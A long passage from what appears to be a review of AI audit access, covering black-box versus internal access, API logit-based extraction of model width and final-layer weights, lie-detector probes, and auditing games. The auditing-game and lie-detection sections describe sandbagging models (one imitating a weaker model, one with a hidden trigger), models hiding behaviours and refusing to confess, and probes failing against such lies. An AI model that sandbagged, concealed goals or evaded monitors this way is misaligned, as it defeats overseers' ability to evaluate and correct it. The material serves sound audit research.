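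Some providers also sell access to embedding models, which turn a text into a vector for uses such as search. These vectors come from a separate model with its own weights, so they aren't the hidden states of the provider's chat model. Suppose two chat models both answer a question with "Paris is the capital of France." The embedding model returns the same vector for both answers, because it receives only the text. The two chat models' hidden states would differ, and might show that one had relied on a supplied passage and the other had not.

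An embedding interface also typically returns one vector for a whole text, while a token cloud requires one for each token. Sending the words one at a time doesn't solve this, because the vectors wouldn't reflect the surrounding text. Even if a provider built its embedding model from its chat model, the further training would change the hidden states. An auditor can still use embeddings to compare an answer with its sources, but the result describes the texts, not the internal state of the model that wrote the answer.

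### The argument for going beyond black-box access

Casper and colleagues' argument can be set out in five premises:

1. A rigorous audit should look for rare and hidden failures as well as common ones.
2. A model has too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. Black-box tests can prove that a failure exists, but without further assumptions they can't prove that none does.
3. Black-box results can mislead. They depend on which prompts the auditor chooses, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying flaw.
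4. Internal access adds better methods. Auditors can use gradients to search for harmful inputs, fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities, and study what it represents internally.
5. Technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce the risk of leaks to a level similar to that of common existing practices.

They conclude that audits meant to provide a high level of scrutiny need white-box and outside-the-box access.

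Tests can miss behavior that appears only on inputs the auditor didn't try. For example, a model might show an ability only when the prompt contains a password of eight random lowercase letters. There are about 209 billion such passwords, so an auditor who tries a million of them has roughly a 1 in 209,000 chance of finding the right one. Fine-tuning the model on correct answers might bring out the ability without the password.

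However, most geometric measurements share a weakness with black-box tests: they depend on which prompts are tested. A barcode built from 4,096 prompts may reveal nothing about a password that isn't in any of them. Gradients help because they direct the search towards harmful inputs, and fine-tuning helps because it changes the model. Recording hidden states doesn't do either, so the argument supports access to gradients and fine-tuning more strongly than it supports access to hidden states alone.

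Casper and colleagues give an example that relies on hidden states, in which an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. They argue that if no classifier could tell from the model's internal representations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, this would be stronger evidence against pandering than any set of sample answers. That is true, but a capable model almost certainly represents a political affiliation that the user states outright. A successful classifier would show only that the information is present, not that it affects the answers. If the classifier failed, the auditor might have picked the wrong layer or type of classifier.

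They point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, came from running a gradient-based search on an open model and trying the results on the closed ones. This shows how powerful gradients are, but also that an auditor with only black-box access can sometimes use another model's gradients instead.

### The case for black-box access as a minimum

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because querying the finished model provides definite evidence about the system under audit. They note that an auditor can't draw definite conclusions from training data, training procedures or architecture, since the same data or design can produce models that behave very differently.

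They also see practical advantages in black-box testing. It exposes few trade secrets, and auditors can run it before release, including on situations that have not yet arisen. The same test works on models with different internal designs. An auditor would have to recalibrate a geometric detector for each model, since the loop pattern in the prompt-injection study varied between models.

Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practices, and that some audits need more, such as log-probabilities. They therefore agree with Casper and colleagues that black-box access is sometimes insufficient, and differ mainly on how often.

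Their mathematical framework helps to decide. They treat an audit as a statistical test of whether a model f meets a requirement, written as g(f) ≤ 0. For a hiring tool that must select two groups at similar rates, g is the difference between two averages minus the permitted gap, and an auditor can estimate averages well by sampling. For a limit on the worst harm that any input in a set S can cause, the requirement is

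$$g(f) = \max_{x \in S} \ell(f(x), x) - \eta \leq 0$$

where ℓ measures the harm of the model's response to input x and η is the limit. The worst response in a sample shows only that the maximum is at least that bad.

If 10,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use produce no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate for such prompts is below about 0.03%. This test requires no access to the model's internals. But the result doesn't rule out failures on prompts that an attacker chooses carefully.

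The framework also shows how the auditor's starting presumption affects a developer's willingness to give access. If the auditor presumes that a model complies until the evidence shows otherwise, the developer has little reason to disclose more, whereas a presumption of noncompliance gives the developer an incentive to offer evidence that the model complies. Hidden states would provide such evidence only if a measurement based on them had a known error rate for the claim in question.

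Black-box results are not guaranteed to be faithful to how an AI system would behave in practice, although Cen and Alur say they are. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes switch to weaker or compressed versions of a model when their servers are busy, without telling evaluators, or update the model during an evaluation. A model may also detect that it is being tested. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, raised this concern about the low rates of deception it found in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

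### Trade secrets, security and privacy

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on its AI law, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

The concern about trade secrets has some basis. A single hidden state reveals how many dimensions a model's hidden states have, and a set from every layer reveals the number of layers. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could infer some architectural details from log-probabilities alone, and that activations and gradients could help them recover parts of the weights.

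The risk depends on what the developer shares, and withholding the weights is not always enough. Casper and colleagues say that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose a significant risk, but that someone could reconstruct the weights from the products of weights and activations. They propose a process for settling disputes over individual requests. They also argue that employees may leak more know-how than auditors would, because AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers. This comparison is fair, but auditors would still add to the risk from employees.

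Evaluations can also create security problems without anyone stealing a model. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, which tests the hacking abilities of OpenAI's models, had misconfigured a supposedly isolated environment, letting the models reach the public internet. The incident supports stricter rules for testing environments, but it is a weak argument against sharing hidden states, because an evaluator can analyse them without giving the model any tools.

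Privacy matters most when an audit uses real conversations. Hidden states encode the text they come from, so an auditor has to protect them as carefully as the conversations. Public or invented prompts avoid this risk, but they can't show how many false alarms a detector would raise in real traffic, where attacks are rare. To measure that, either the auditor needs users' data or the developer has to run the detector and report only the counts.

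Charnock and colleagues add that supervising evaluators takes up staff time. They think developers can handle most of these risks with safeguards that other industries already use, and describe AL2 as "clearly within reach". They are more cautious about AL3, which they call experimental.

### What outside evaluators have received

Public accounts of evaluations in 2025 show that some evaluators got much more access than ordinary customers, but none of these accounts describes access to a closed model's hidden states.

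In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. It named the American and British government AI institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its outside partners. With early versions, assessors can see how a model's behaviour changes during development, but they still test each version through its outputs.

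The British institute, UK AISI, later received deeper access to OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI says it provided unreleased prototypes, models with certain guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the chain of thought of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off selected protections during testing so UK AISI could test parts of the system separately. Switching them off addresses one of Casper and colleagues' complaints about black-box testing, that auditors can't study a model apart from its filters. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI also gave UK AISI and its American counterpart details such as known weaknesses and safety filters' scores.

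Other evaluators reviewed documents. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the methods and evidence behind Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. For its analysis of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used OpenAI's private statements about the expected capabilities of its future models. Outside experts also commented on drafts of OpenAI's risk assessment for gpt-oss, an open-weight model.

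Evaluators often had little time. Charnock and colleagues found that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days described as appropriate for most evaluations in the European code. No developer appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. A week is enough to run existing tests, but probably not to choose layers, set thresholds and build null models for an unfamiliar system.

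According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model by January 2026. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew that month, the pilots by METR, Apollo Research and the two government institutes went no deeper than tests through an API, limited internal documents, chains of thought, models with reduced safeguards, one staff interview and private assurances from the company. An evaluator with that access could not have computed any of the six measurements.

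Both papers rely largely on public information, and developers don't publish everything. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside testing without naming the testers, so some evaluators may have had deeper access under undisclosed agreements.

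## What a model's outputs reveal about its internal geometry

An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs can learn something about its hidden states, because the model computes its logits directly from the last hidden state. If an interface returned every logit, an outsider could in principle reconstruct the geometry of the last layer, though not of any earlier one. Commercial interfaces return much less, and providers restricted them further after researchers showed how much outsiders could learn from them.

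### Why logits fill only a small subspace

The last step of a language model multiplies the final hidden state h, which has d numbers, by a fixed matrix W with one row for each of the v entries in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

The result z is a list of v logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden state. LLaMA 7B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden states of length 4,096.

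Suppose a toy model has hidden states of length d = 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, and the rows of its output matrix W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A hidden state (a, b) then gives the logits (a, b, a + b). The third logit is the sum of the other two, so every logit vector lies in the same plane, whatever the prompt. An outsider who collected many of these vectors and found that they all lay in one plane could infer that the hidden states have length 2.

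For a model of any width d, logit vectors from many prompts span at most d dimensions, and they span exactly d if the hidden states vary in every direction and no column of W is redundant. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to measure the width of six open models, and were right to within about two dimensions for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because at ordinary numerical precision its hidden states use only 757 directions. The method therefore measures how many directions a model's hidden states use, which may be fewer than its width.

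Carlini and colleagues also found the widths of five OpenAI models available only through an API, and OpenAI confirmed all five. They published 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, two older models, but withheld the figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo at OpenAI's request. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at 4,096. Their measurements gave a value between 4,600 and 4,650, but they chose 4,096 because developers usually pick powers of two and corrupted outputs would inflate the count.

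Interfaces usually return log-probabilities instead of logits, but this makes little difference if they return them for the whole vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the softmax function loses no other information about the logits. Finlayson and colleagues show that subtracting the average from the log-probabilities gives vectors that again lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions.

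### From an ellipse back to a circle

Finding the plane does not recover the hidden states, because the outsider can choose any two axes in it, and the resulting coordinates may be stretched or skewed versions of the true ones. In the toy model, the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but their logit vectors, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A token graph built directly from logits could therefore have the wrong edges.

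The model's final normalisation supplies the missing information. Just before multiplying by W, most current models divide the hidden state by its overall size, which gives every hidden state the same length. If that length is 1, the toy model's hidden states all lie on a circle, with a² + b² = 1. The squared length of a logit vector is then

$$a^2 + b^2 + (a + b)^2 = 2 + 2ab$$

This ranges from 1, when a = −b, to 3, when a = b. The logit vectors therefore trace an ellipse with a longest radius of √3 and a shortest radius of 1. The outsider can see this ellipse and shrink its long axis by a factor of √3 to get a circle. The vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are then at right angles, as the original hidden states were.

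With more dimensions, the circle becomes a sphere and the ellipse an ellipsoid, which has the equation

$$x^\top A x = 1$$

Here x contains the d coordinates of a logit vector within the subspace, and A is a symmetric matrix that describes the ellipsoid. A has d(d + 1)/2 unknown entries, or about 8.4 million for d = 4,096, and each logit vector supplies one equation. Carlini and colleagues show that this reconstruction is possible but say they have an efficient algorithm only for the earlier, skewed version. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) reports the full reconstruction on an artificial model of width 64, which recovered W almost exactly, apart from a rotation.

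That rotation is impossible to recover. Once the ellipse is a circle again, nothing shows where the original axes were. If R is any rotation or reflection, replacing every hidden state h with Rh and W with WRᵀ gives the same logits:

$$(WR^\top)(Rh) = Wh$$

Carlini and colleagues prove that a developer could change part of a transformer and adjust the rest to match, leaving its outputs identical for every prompt. Further querying therefore could not tell the two versions apart.

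### The token graph of the last layer

Rotations and reflections preserve every angle, and so every cosine. In principle, an auditor with the full logits for every token of a text could therefore build the exact token proximity graph of the last layer at any threshold τ. This follows from the algebra, but nobody appears to have tested it on a real model.

The auditor would recover the hidden states after the division by size. Dividing a vector by its size doesn't change its direction, so their cosines equal those of the original last-layer hidden states. Many models next multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, but the outputs don't reveal these weights separately from W, so an auditor could not get the cosines after that multiplication. LayerNorm, an older form of normalisation, also subtracts the average of the coordinates before dividing, and the recovered cosines would include that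 change.

What full logits reveal about the last layer depends on whether the auditor can complete the ellipsoid step:

| Last-layer measurement | From the subspace alone | After fitting the ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Yes | Yes |
| Linear probe | Yes | Yes |
| Cosines and token graph | No | Yes |
| Barcode of hidden states scaled to equal length | No | Yes |
| Barcode of hidden states at their original lengths | No | No |

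The linear probe is the easiest of the geometric measurements to reproduce. Any weighted sum of a hidden state's coordinates is also a weighted sum of the logits if W has no redundant columns. The auditor could therefore train the probe directly on the logits and skip the reconstruction.

The token graph also requires logits at every position in the text. An auditor could get these logits by submitting each prefix of the text as a separate prompt, because each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. A chat interface would complicate this by adding its own tokens after the prompt, so the final position would no longer belong to the auditor's text.

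Even a perfect reconstruction would not reproduce Sayeedi's graphs, which came from layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and layer 30 of 32 in Phi-3-Mini. Holmström and colleagues found that cosines drop in the late layers of most model families, so a threshold chosen for Qwen's layer 24 might produce almost no edges at layer 28.

Small errors in the logits would also affect the graph more than the width. Khilar added random noise to the logits of the artificial model and still recovered its width correctly at every level tested, up to noise about as large as the logits, but the error in the reconstructed W grew in proportion to the noise. A provider that added noise to its outputs could therefore spoil the token graph without hiding the width.

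### Why earlier layers stay hidden

Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their method beyond the last layer. The final multiplication is linear, but the layers below it include non-linear steps that linear algebra cannot undo. A simple example shows that a new technique alone would not solve the problem.

A model's outputs can't determine the token graph at every layer, even if the auditor has all the logits and unlimited computing power. Any model can be given two extra layers that leave its logits exactly the same for every prompt. The first adds the same long vector to every hidden state, and the second subtracts it. Between these layers, all the hidden states share a large common part. If the added vector's squared length is nine times that of each original hidden state, two tokens whose hidden states were at right angles to each other and to the added vector now have a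 cosine of 0.9, so the graph would join them at τ = 0.81.

Training is unlikely to produce exactly this pair of layers, but the massive activations in Llama 2 7B are similar. They appear in early layers and stay nearly constant until shortly before the last layer. An auditor who reconstructed the last layer therefore could not assume that the middle layers had the same geometry.

Khilar's preprint, published in June 2026, examines how much the last hidden states reveal about the weights of the block just below them. In one artificial model, the input varied in 8 directions and passed through a non-linear block with 32 neurons. The resulting hidden states, of length 64, spanned 40 dimensions but had an estimated intrinsic dimension of only 7 to 8. Measuring only the dimension of the subspace they spanned would miss this lower intrinsic dimension.

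The outputs did not reveal the block's weights. Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 entries (87.5%) in the block's first matrix without affecting the output, because the changes acted only in directions that the input never used. Adding two neurons that cancelled each other also left the output the same, so an outsider could not tell how many neurons the block had.

The 87.5% figure is specific to this example, where the inputs use only 8 of the 64 available directions. If they used all 64, this particular freedom would disappear. Cancelling neurons do not depend on how many directions the inputs use. Khilar says that the mathematics is not new and leaves a proof for realistic architectures to future work.

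The experiment also concerns weights rather than token graphs. In Khilar's examples, the block's weights change but the hidden states entering it stay the same, so the cosines between those states don't change. The example with two extra layers is needed to show that the geometry itself can change without affecting the outputs.

### How providers restricted their interfaces

When Carlini and colleagues ran their tests in early 2024, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. But it also let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, through a setting called logit bias. The researchers combined the two features to reconstruct the full set of logits. They recovered the final matrix of the ada and babbage models, apart from an unknown linear map, for less than $20.

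Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested defences including removing logit bias, forbidding customers to combine it with log-probabilities, and adding noise. OpenAI had already stopped returning log-probabilities for tokens in the customer's own prompt. Those log-probabilities would have been useful for building a token graph.

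According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, most commercial providers now return no more than the log-probability of the token the model produced, and no longer offer logit bias. Posts on OpenAI's developer forum suggest that some reasoning models don't return even that log-probability. Nobody has published a way to recover the last layer's token graph under these restrictions.

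Finlayson and colleagues had argued against such restrictions. They see the subspace as a signature that lets customers check which model they are using. In one test, logits from a checkpoint of Pythia-70M, a small open model, fit that checkpoint's subspace but not the subspaces of the checkpoints just before and after it. If the logits change but the subspace stays the same, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or updated only part of the model. If the subspace changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it.

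Brundage and colleagues describe a problem in which providers change models during an evaluation without telling the evaluator. An auditor could help detect this by comparing the subspace at the start and end of the evaluation, without seeing any weights. The API changes that protect trade secrets also make this check much harder for outsiders, although a developer could give an auditor full log-probabilities under a private agreement.

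*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, published in July 2026, tests what can still be inferred from single log-probabilities. Its method, NightVision, collects enough of them to estimate the dimension of the subspace, and thus the model's width, then uses response times to estimate the number of layers and parameters. On 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exact for four models and within 10% for twelve, but off by 49 to 64% for some others.

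For a model of width 4,096, an error of 23% is about 940 dimensions. The errors are partly due to limited budgets, since collecting too few outputs reveals only some of the directions the model uses. Even the largest budget was too small for Llama 3.1 8B. In models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of layer and parameter counts were off by about 53% on average, even when the researchers supplied the correct width.

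The method is also expensive. Models with billions of parameters required more than 2 × 10¹¹ tokens, which would cost at least $200,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. The largest token budget tested, about 8 × 10¹¹, would cost $800,000. The auditor would get rough estimates of three numbers that the developer already knows exactly, but would not learn the cosine between any two tokens.

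### The topology of the vocabulary

*Black-Box Inference* assumes that the interface returns some log-probabilities. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* describes a method that could work with text alone, because an auditor can estimate probabilities by repeating a prompt and counting the responses. This method also has a different target, the fixed input embeddings of the vocabulary before the model has processed any text.

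The idea comes from the study of physical systems, where researchers can sometimes reconstruct hidden movements from a long enough series of measurements. Here, the researcher keeps the beginning of the prompt fixed, changes only the last token, and records the probabilities of the tokens in the response. Two vocabulary tokens with nearby embeddings should give similar probabilities. If the embeddings lie on a smooth surface of dimension k, the paper proves that the measurements generally reproduce the surface's topology when

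$$m\ell > 2k$$

where m is the number of response tokens and ℓ is the number of probabilities recorded for each. This form assumes that ℓ is no larger than the model's width and m is no larger than its context window, the longest stretch of text it can process.

The researchers tested this on Llemma-7B, an open model trained for mathematics. They took k to be at most 28, so they needed more than 56 measurements per vocabulary token, and they collected 90 (three probabilities for each of 30 response tokens). They then estimated the local dimension around each token from these measurements and compared it with the dimension in the model's real embeddings. The method distinguished tokens with unusually low local dimension from the rest, but its estimates were noisy and tended towards 10, the typical value. Most embeddings had a higher dimension at short distances than at longer ones, and the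 method mainly detected the lower dimension.

The proof assumes that the model is a smooth function, and the result holds for "generic" models, meaning all except a set that is small in a technical sense. An auditor can't check whether a particular closed model belongs to that set. The test on Llemma-7B checked only dimension, in a single model whose embeddings were already public.

An auditor would also learn less than the word "topology" suggests. Two shapes have the same topology if one can be stretched and bent into the other without tearing or gluing, so distances and cosines can change freely. The paper lists persistent homology among the features that survive, but its barcodes depend on distances, so they can change too. For example, the unit square has a loop that begins at 1 and ends at 1.41. If we stretch the square to ten times its width, the loop begins at 10 and ends at 10.05.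 The shape still has a loop, but its bar has almost disappeared relative to the rectangle's size.

A vocabulary is a finite set of separate points, and any two such sets of the same size strictly have the same topology. The theorem therefore gives information only about the smooth surface assumed to contain the embeddings. It can't be used to work out which tokens are close to each other, or how the model represents a supplied passage or an answer.

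### Open models as stand-ins

An auditor who can't measure a closed model might measure an open one instead and assume the two are similar. The best argument for this is that different models seem to develop related geometries. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable. To test this, they compared each item's nearest neighbours in a language model with its nearest neighbours in an image model. Language models that predicted text better tended to agree more with the image models.

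Convergence would also explain some regularities across language models, such as the repeated peak in intrinsic dimension and the greater spread of poisoned prompts. The attacks that transferred from open models to GPT-4 and Claude 2 suggest that these models share some vulnerabilities, although models can share a vulnerability without having the same geometry.

The measured agreement is still far from complete. In Huh and colleagues' comparison of language and image models, the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 means that all the neighbours match. Two language models might agree more closely, but an auditor needs them to agree on the specific measurement, and the evidence for that is worse. Cosines between the last tokens of different prompts are so much higher in Pythia than in Llama and Mistral models that a threshold of 0.5 would connect most pairs in Pythia and leave most unconnected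 in the other two.

Fay and colleagues' loop counts also differed between models. An auditor who used Mistral 7B as a stand-in for Phi-3-mini would have predicted the wrong direction for the effect of poisoned prompts in the last layer.

Models from the same developer are not necessarily safe substitutes, because architectures can differ within a family, as they do in Qwen2.5. Even neighbouring checkpoints of one model had different subspaces in Finlayson and colleagues' test. A different subspace shows that two closely related models are not identical, but it doesn't prove that their token graphs differ much.

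The number of open models tested also limits what can be inferred about a closed one. If the six models in the prompt-injection study had been a random sample from a large population, finding greater spread in all six would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with its absence in up to 39% of that population. But they came from only three families, and the closed model may differ from all of them in size, architecture and training.

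An auditor could train an open model to imitate the closed model's answers very closely, but the example with two extra layers shows that even models with identical logits can have different token graphs. The auditor therefore can't use the open model's graph to certify what happens inside the closed model.

An open model is a more useful stand-in for a closed one when the claim is about the closed model's text. An auditor could pass the closed model's answers and their source passages through an open model, then use the open model's hidden states to detect hallucinations. If people label a sample of those answers, the auditor can measure the detector's error rate on that closed model without assuming that the two models have similar geometries. The hidden states would reflect how the open model processes the answers. The detector would also have to outperform simpler tools that use only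 the text.

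## How much internal access improves an audit

Sharing hidden states takes a developer time and carries some risk, so an auditor who requests them should be able to say how much this access would improve the audit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests this by varying three resources together: how much of the model the auditor can see, how many queries they can make, and how large a neural network they can train to do the audit. This design also shows whether more of one resource can make up for less of another.

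### Fairness gaps and falsified answers

In the first of three tasks, the auditor estimates a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with five inputs each, then trained auditing networks to estimate the gaps using 4 to 100 queries. Access to the classifiers' raw scores and hidden layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger auditing network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing network was large enough to use them. This fits Cen and Alur's earlier point that an auditor can estimate averages well by sampling outputs.

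In the second task, the auditor must catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The simulated developer chose a similar input for which the model made the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. Auditors who saw only the predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, however many queries they made. The raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle one almost nothing and the first one 0.05. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains details of the substituted input that later layers lose.

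The result depends heavily on how the developer cheats. When the developer instead picked the nearest input with the opposite prediction, the raw score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly. The simulated developer also handed over the genuine hidden layers for the substituted input, but a developer who falsifies answers might falsify those too. Goyal and colleagues argue that this would be harder to do convincingly, but they did not test it.

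### Lies told on instruction

Only the third task used language models, four open-weight ones with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The conversations came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest replies. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city, and a system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. The auditing network received the question and the reply, but not the system prompt. These are the average AUROCs over the four models with the largest auditing network:

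| What the auditor can use | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and a summary of log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five earlier layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Across all sample sizes, the layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden states (0.90) did slightly worse than one with 100 transcripts and a single layer (0.92). More transcripts therefore made up for most, but not all, of the missing access. Making the auditing network 25 times larger added at most 0.035, and a simple logistic regression on the same data did about as well.

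The benefit of full access varied between models. With 3,000 transcripts and a smaller auditing network, the text alone gave 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma, so full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma. All these figures are averages over 64 runs. The paper's contour plots show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, so they overstate what an auditor should expect from a single attempt.

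The comparison probably exaggerates the value of hidden states. The auditing network received the text as compressed word counts, without word order, so it had little chance of checking facts. But every lie in this task is a wrong answer to a question the model normally gets right, so an auditor with no access to the model could catch nearly all of them by looking up facts, such as whether Bishkek is a city.

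The hidden states also came from runs that included the system prompt, so the auditing network may have detected the instruction to deceive rather than the lie. The text-only auditor was not given that instruction, but an auditor who could read the system prompt would not need hidden states to find it.

Earlier layers may contain as much information as the last one, despite the small gains from adding them. Goyal and colleagues always added layers from the output inwards, and the first one had already brought the AUROC close to 1. A middle layer might have done just as well if they had started there. The log-probability summary has only eight numbers, so the experiment doesn't show how well an auditor could do with complete logits, which are enough to train a linear probe of the last layer.

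The researchers averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a reply at each layer, leaving one point per reply and layer. The experiment therefore provides evidence about classifiers of averaged hidden states, but not about graphs or barcodes.

### Lies of a new kind

Goyal and colleagues then applied the trained auditing networks to other kinds of lie, without retraining them. With all the layers and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Each cell shows the result from text alone, then from all the layers:

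| Kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous answer | 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.41 / 0.68 | 0.63 / 0.87 | none |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 / 0.49 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.53 / 0.74 | none |
| Misdescribing its own character | 0.73 / 0.81 | none | none | 0.65 / 0.79 |

Full access was still better than text alone in all eight cases, raising the average from 0.54 to 0.68. But for wrong answers to hazardous questions, all three models had higher scores with only text and log-probabilities (0.57, 0.56 and 0.76) than with every layer. Increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised full-access scores on the original kind of lie by about 0.05, but lowered them on new kinds from 0.70 to 0.67. The auditing networks had probably learned details specific to the lies in their training data.

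For Llama's denials of knowledge, simply checking whether the reply denies knowing the answer works much better than the auditing network. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.92 for this rule on the same dataset. But the rule can't distinguish a false denial from an honest one.

To test this harder distinction, Al Zami and colleagues selected Llama's replies that said exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. They first tried directions in hidden-state space, found by having the model play honest and deceptive characters. These scored no better than random directions on Llama. They then built another direction by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest replies on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on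 the fourth.

This is the best argument here for internal access. A reader of the transcript can't tell whether such a denial is a lie, because that depends on what the model knows. But when Al Zami and colleagues limited false alarms to 1% of honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they tested caught half of the lies on any model.

Other studies found similar failures. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.95 for linear probes tested on the kind of data they were trained on. When a probe trained on one unusual kind of lie was applied to other kinds, the AUROC fell to about 0.28, which means the probe usually rated lies as more truthful than honest answers. Training on all the kinds together restored high scores, so the hidden states did contain usable information. To extract it, an auditor needs labelled examples of the right kind of lie,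 which are hard to get.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated instructed lies from truthful replies with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00, compared with 0.53 to 0.72 for lies told without instruction. At the cut-off used in practice, it flagged 9% of the uninstructed lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter model. According to the paper, these lies were subtle, so missing them doesn't prove that the detector is broken. But uninstructed lies are the ones an auditor most needs to find, and they made up less than a tenth of the deceptive replies in the test data.

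### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden flaw and challenge another team to find it. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to an API did not. This result supports giving auditors deeper access, but it doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did. An auditor might find evidence of a hidden objective by reading the training data, without measuring any hidden states. One team's failure also doesn't show that API access is never enough.

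*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which even extensive access was not enough. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which of them deliberately underperformed. Cedar underperformed on many tasks and Oak only on hacking challenges, unless the input contained a hidden trigger. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

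The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply linear probes to the hidden states. It classified only one model correctly and concluded that Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, was the only model fit for deployment. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate the full next-token probabilities of a weaker model, so its answers looked like those of a genuinely less able model.

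The linear probes gave Cedar higher deception scores than a trusted reference model on many tasks. The blue team did not trust the scores, partly because double negatives in a harmless model also produced high ones. Later analysis confirmed that the probes had correctly flagged Cedar, but they did not work on Oak. Cedar's hidden states contained useful evidence, but the team had no good way to tell it apart from false alarms.

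The team then had another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer restored its performance, and the team finished with two of the five models classified correctly. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised accuracy there by about 35 percentage points. Fine-tuning also raised one harmless model's score on a science test by 10 points, so it can cause false alarms.

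The blue team's most effective method was fine-tuning, which none of the geometric measurements requires. The game had only one blue team and a few models, so it can't provide detection rates for any method. Its rules also prevented the red team from training models specifically to defeat detectors based on hidden states. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites earlier studies that found internal signals can stop working when a model is optimised against them.

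### When black-box tools do better

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on a much larger set of models. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model through ordinary chat, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit counted as successful if any guess was right.

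With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The three best tools were all black-box and raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Each used a second language model to write many varied prompts, for example by supplying the first words of the target's reply. Tools that used hidden states helped with one of the easier groups of models, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. One white-box tool, which added an "honesty" vector to the hidden states, reduced overall success to 22.3%.

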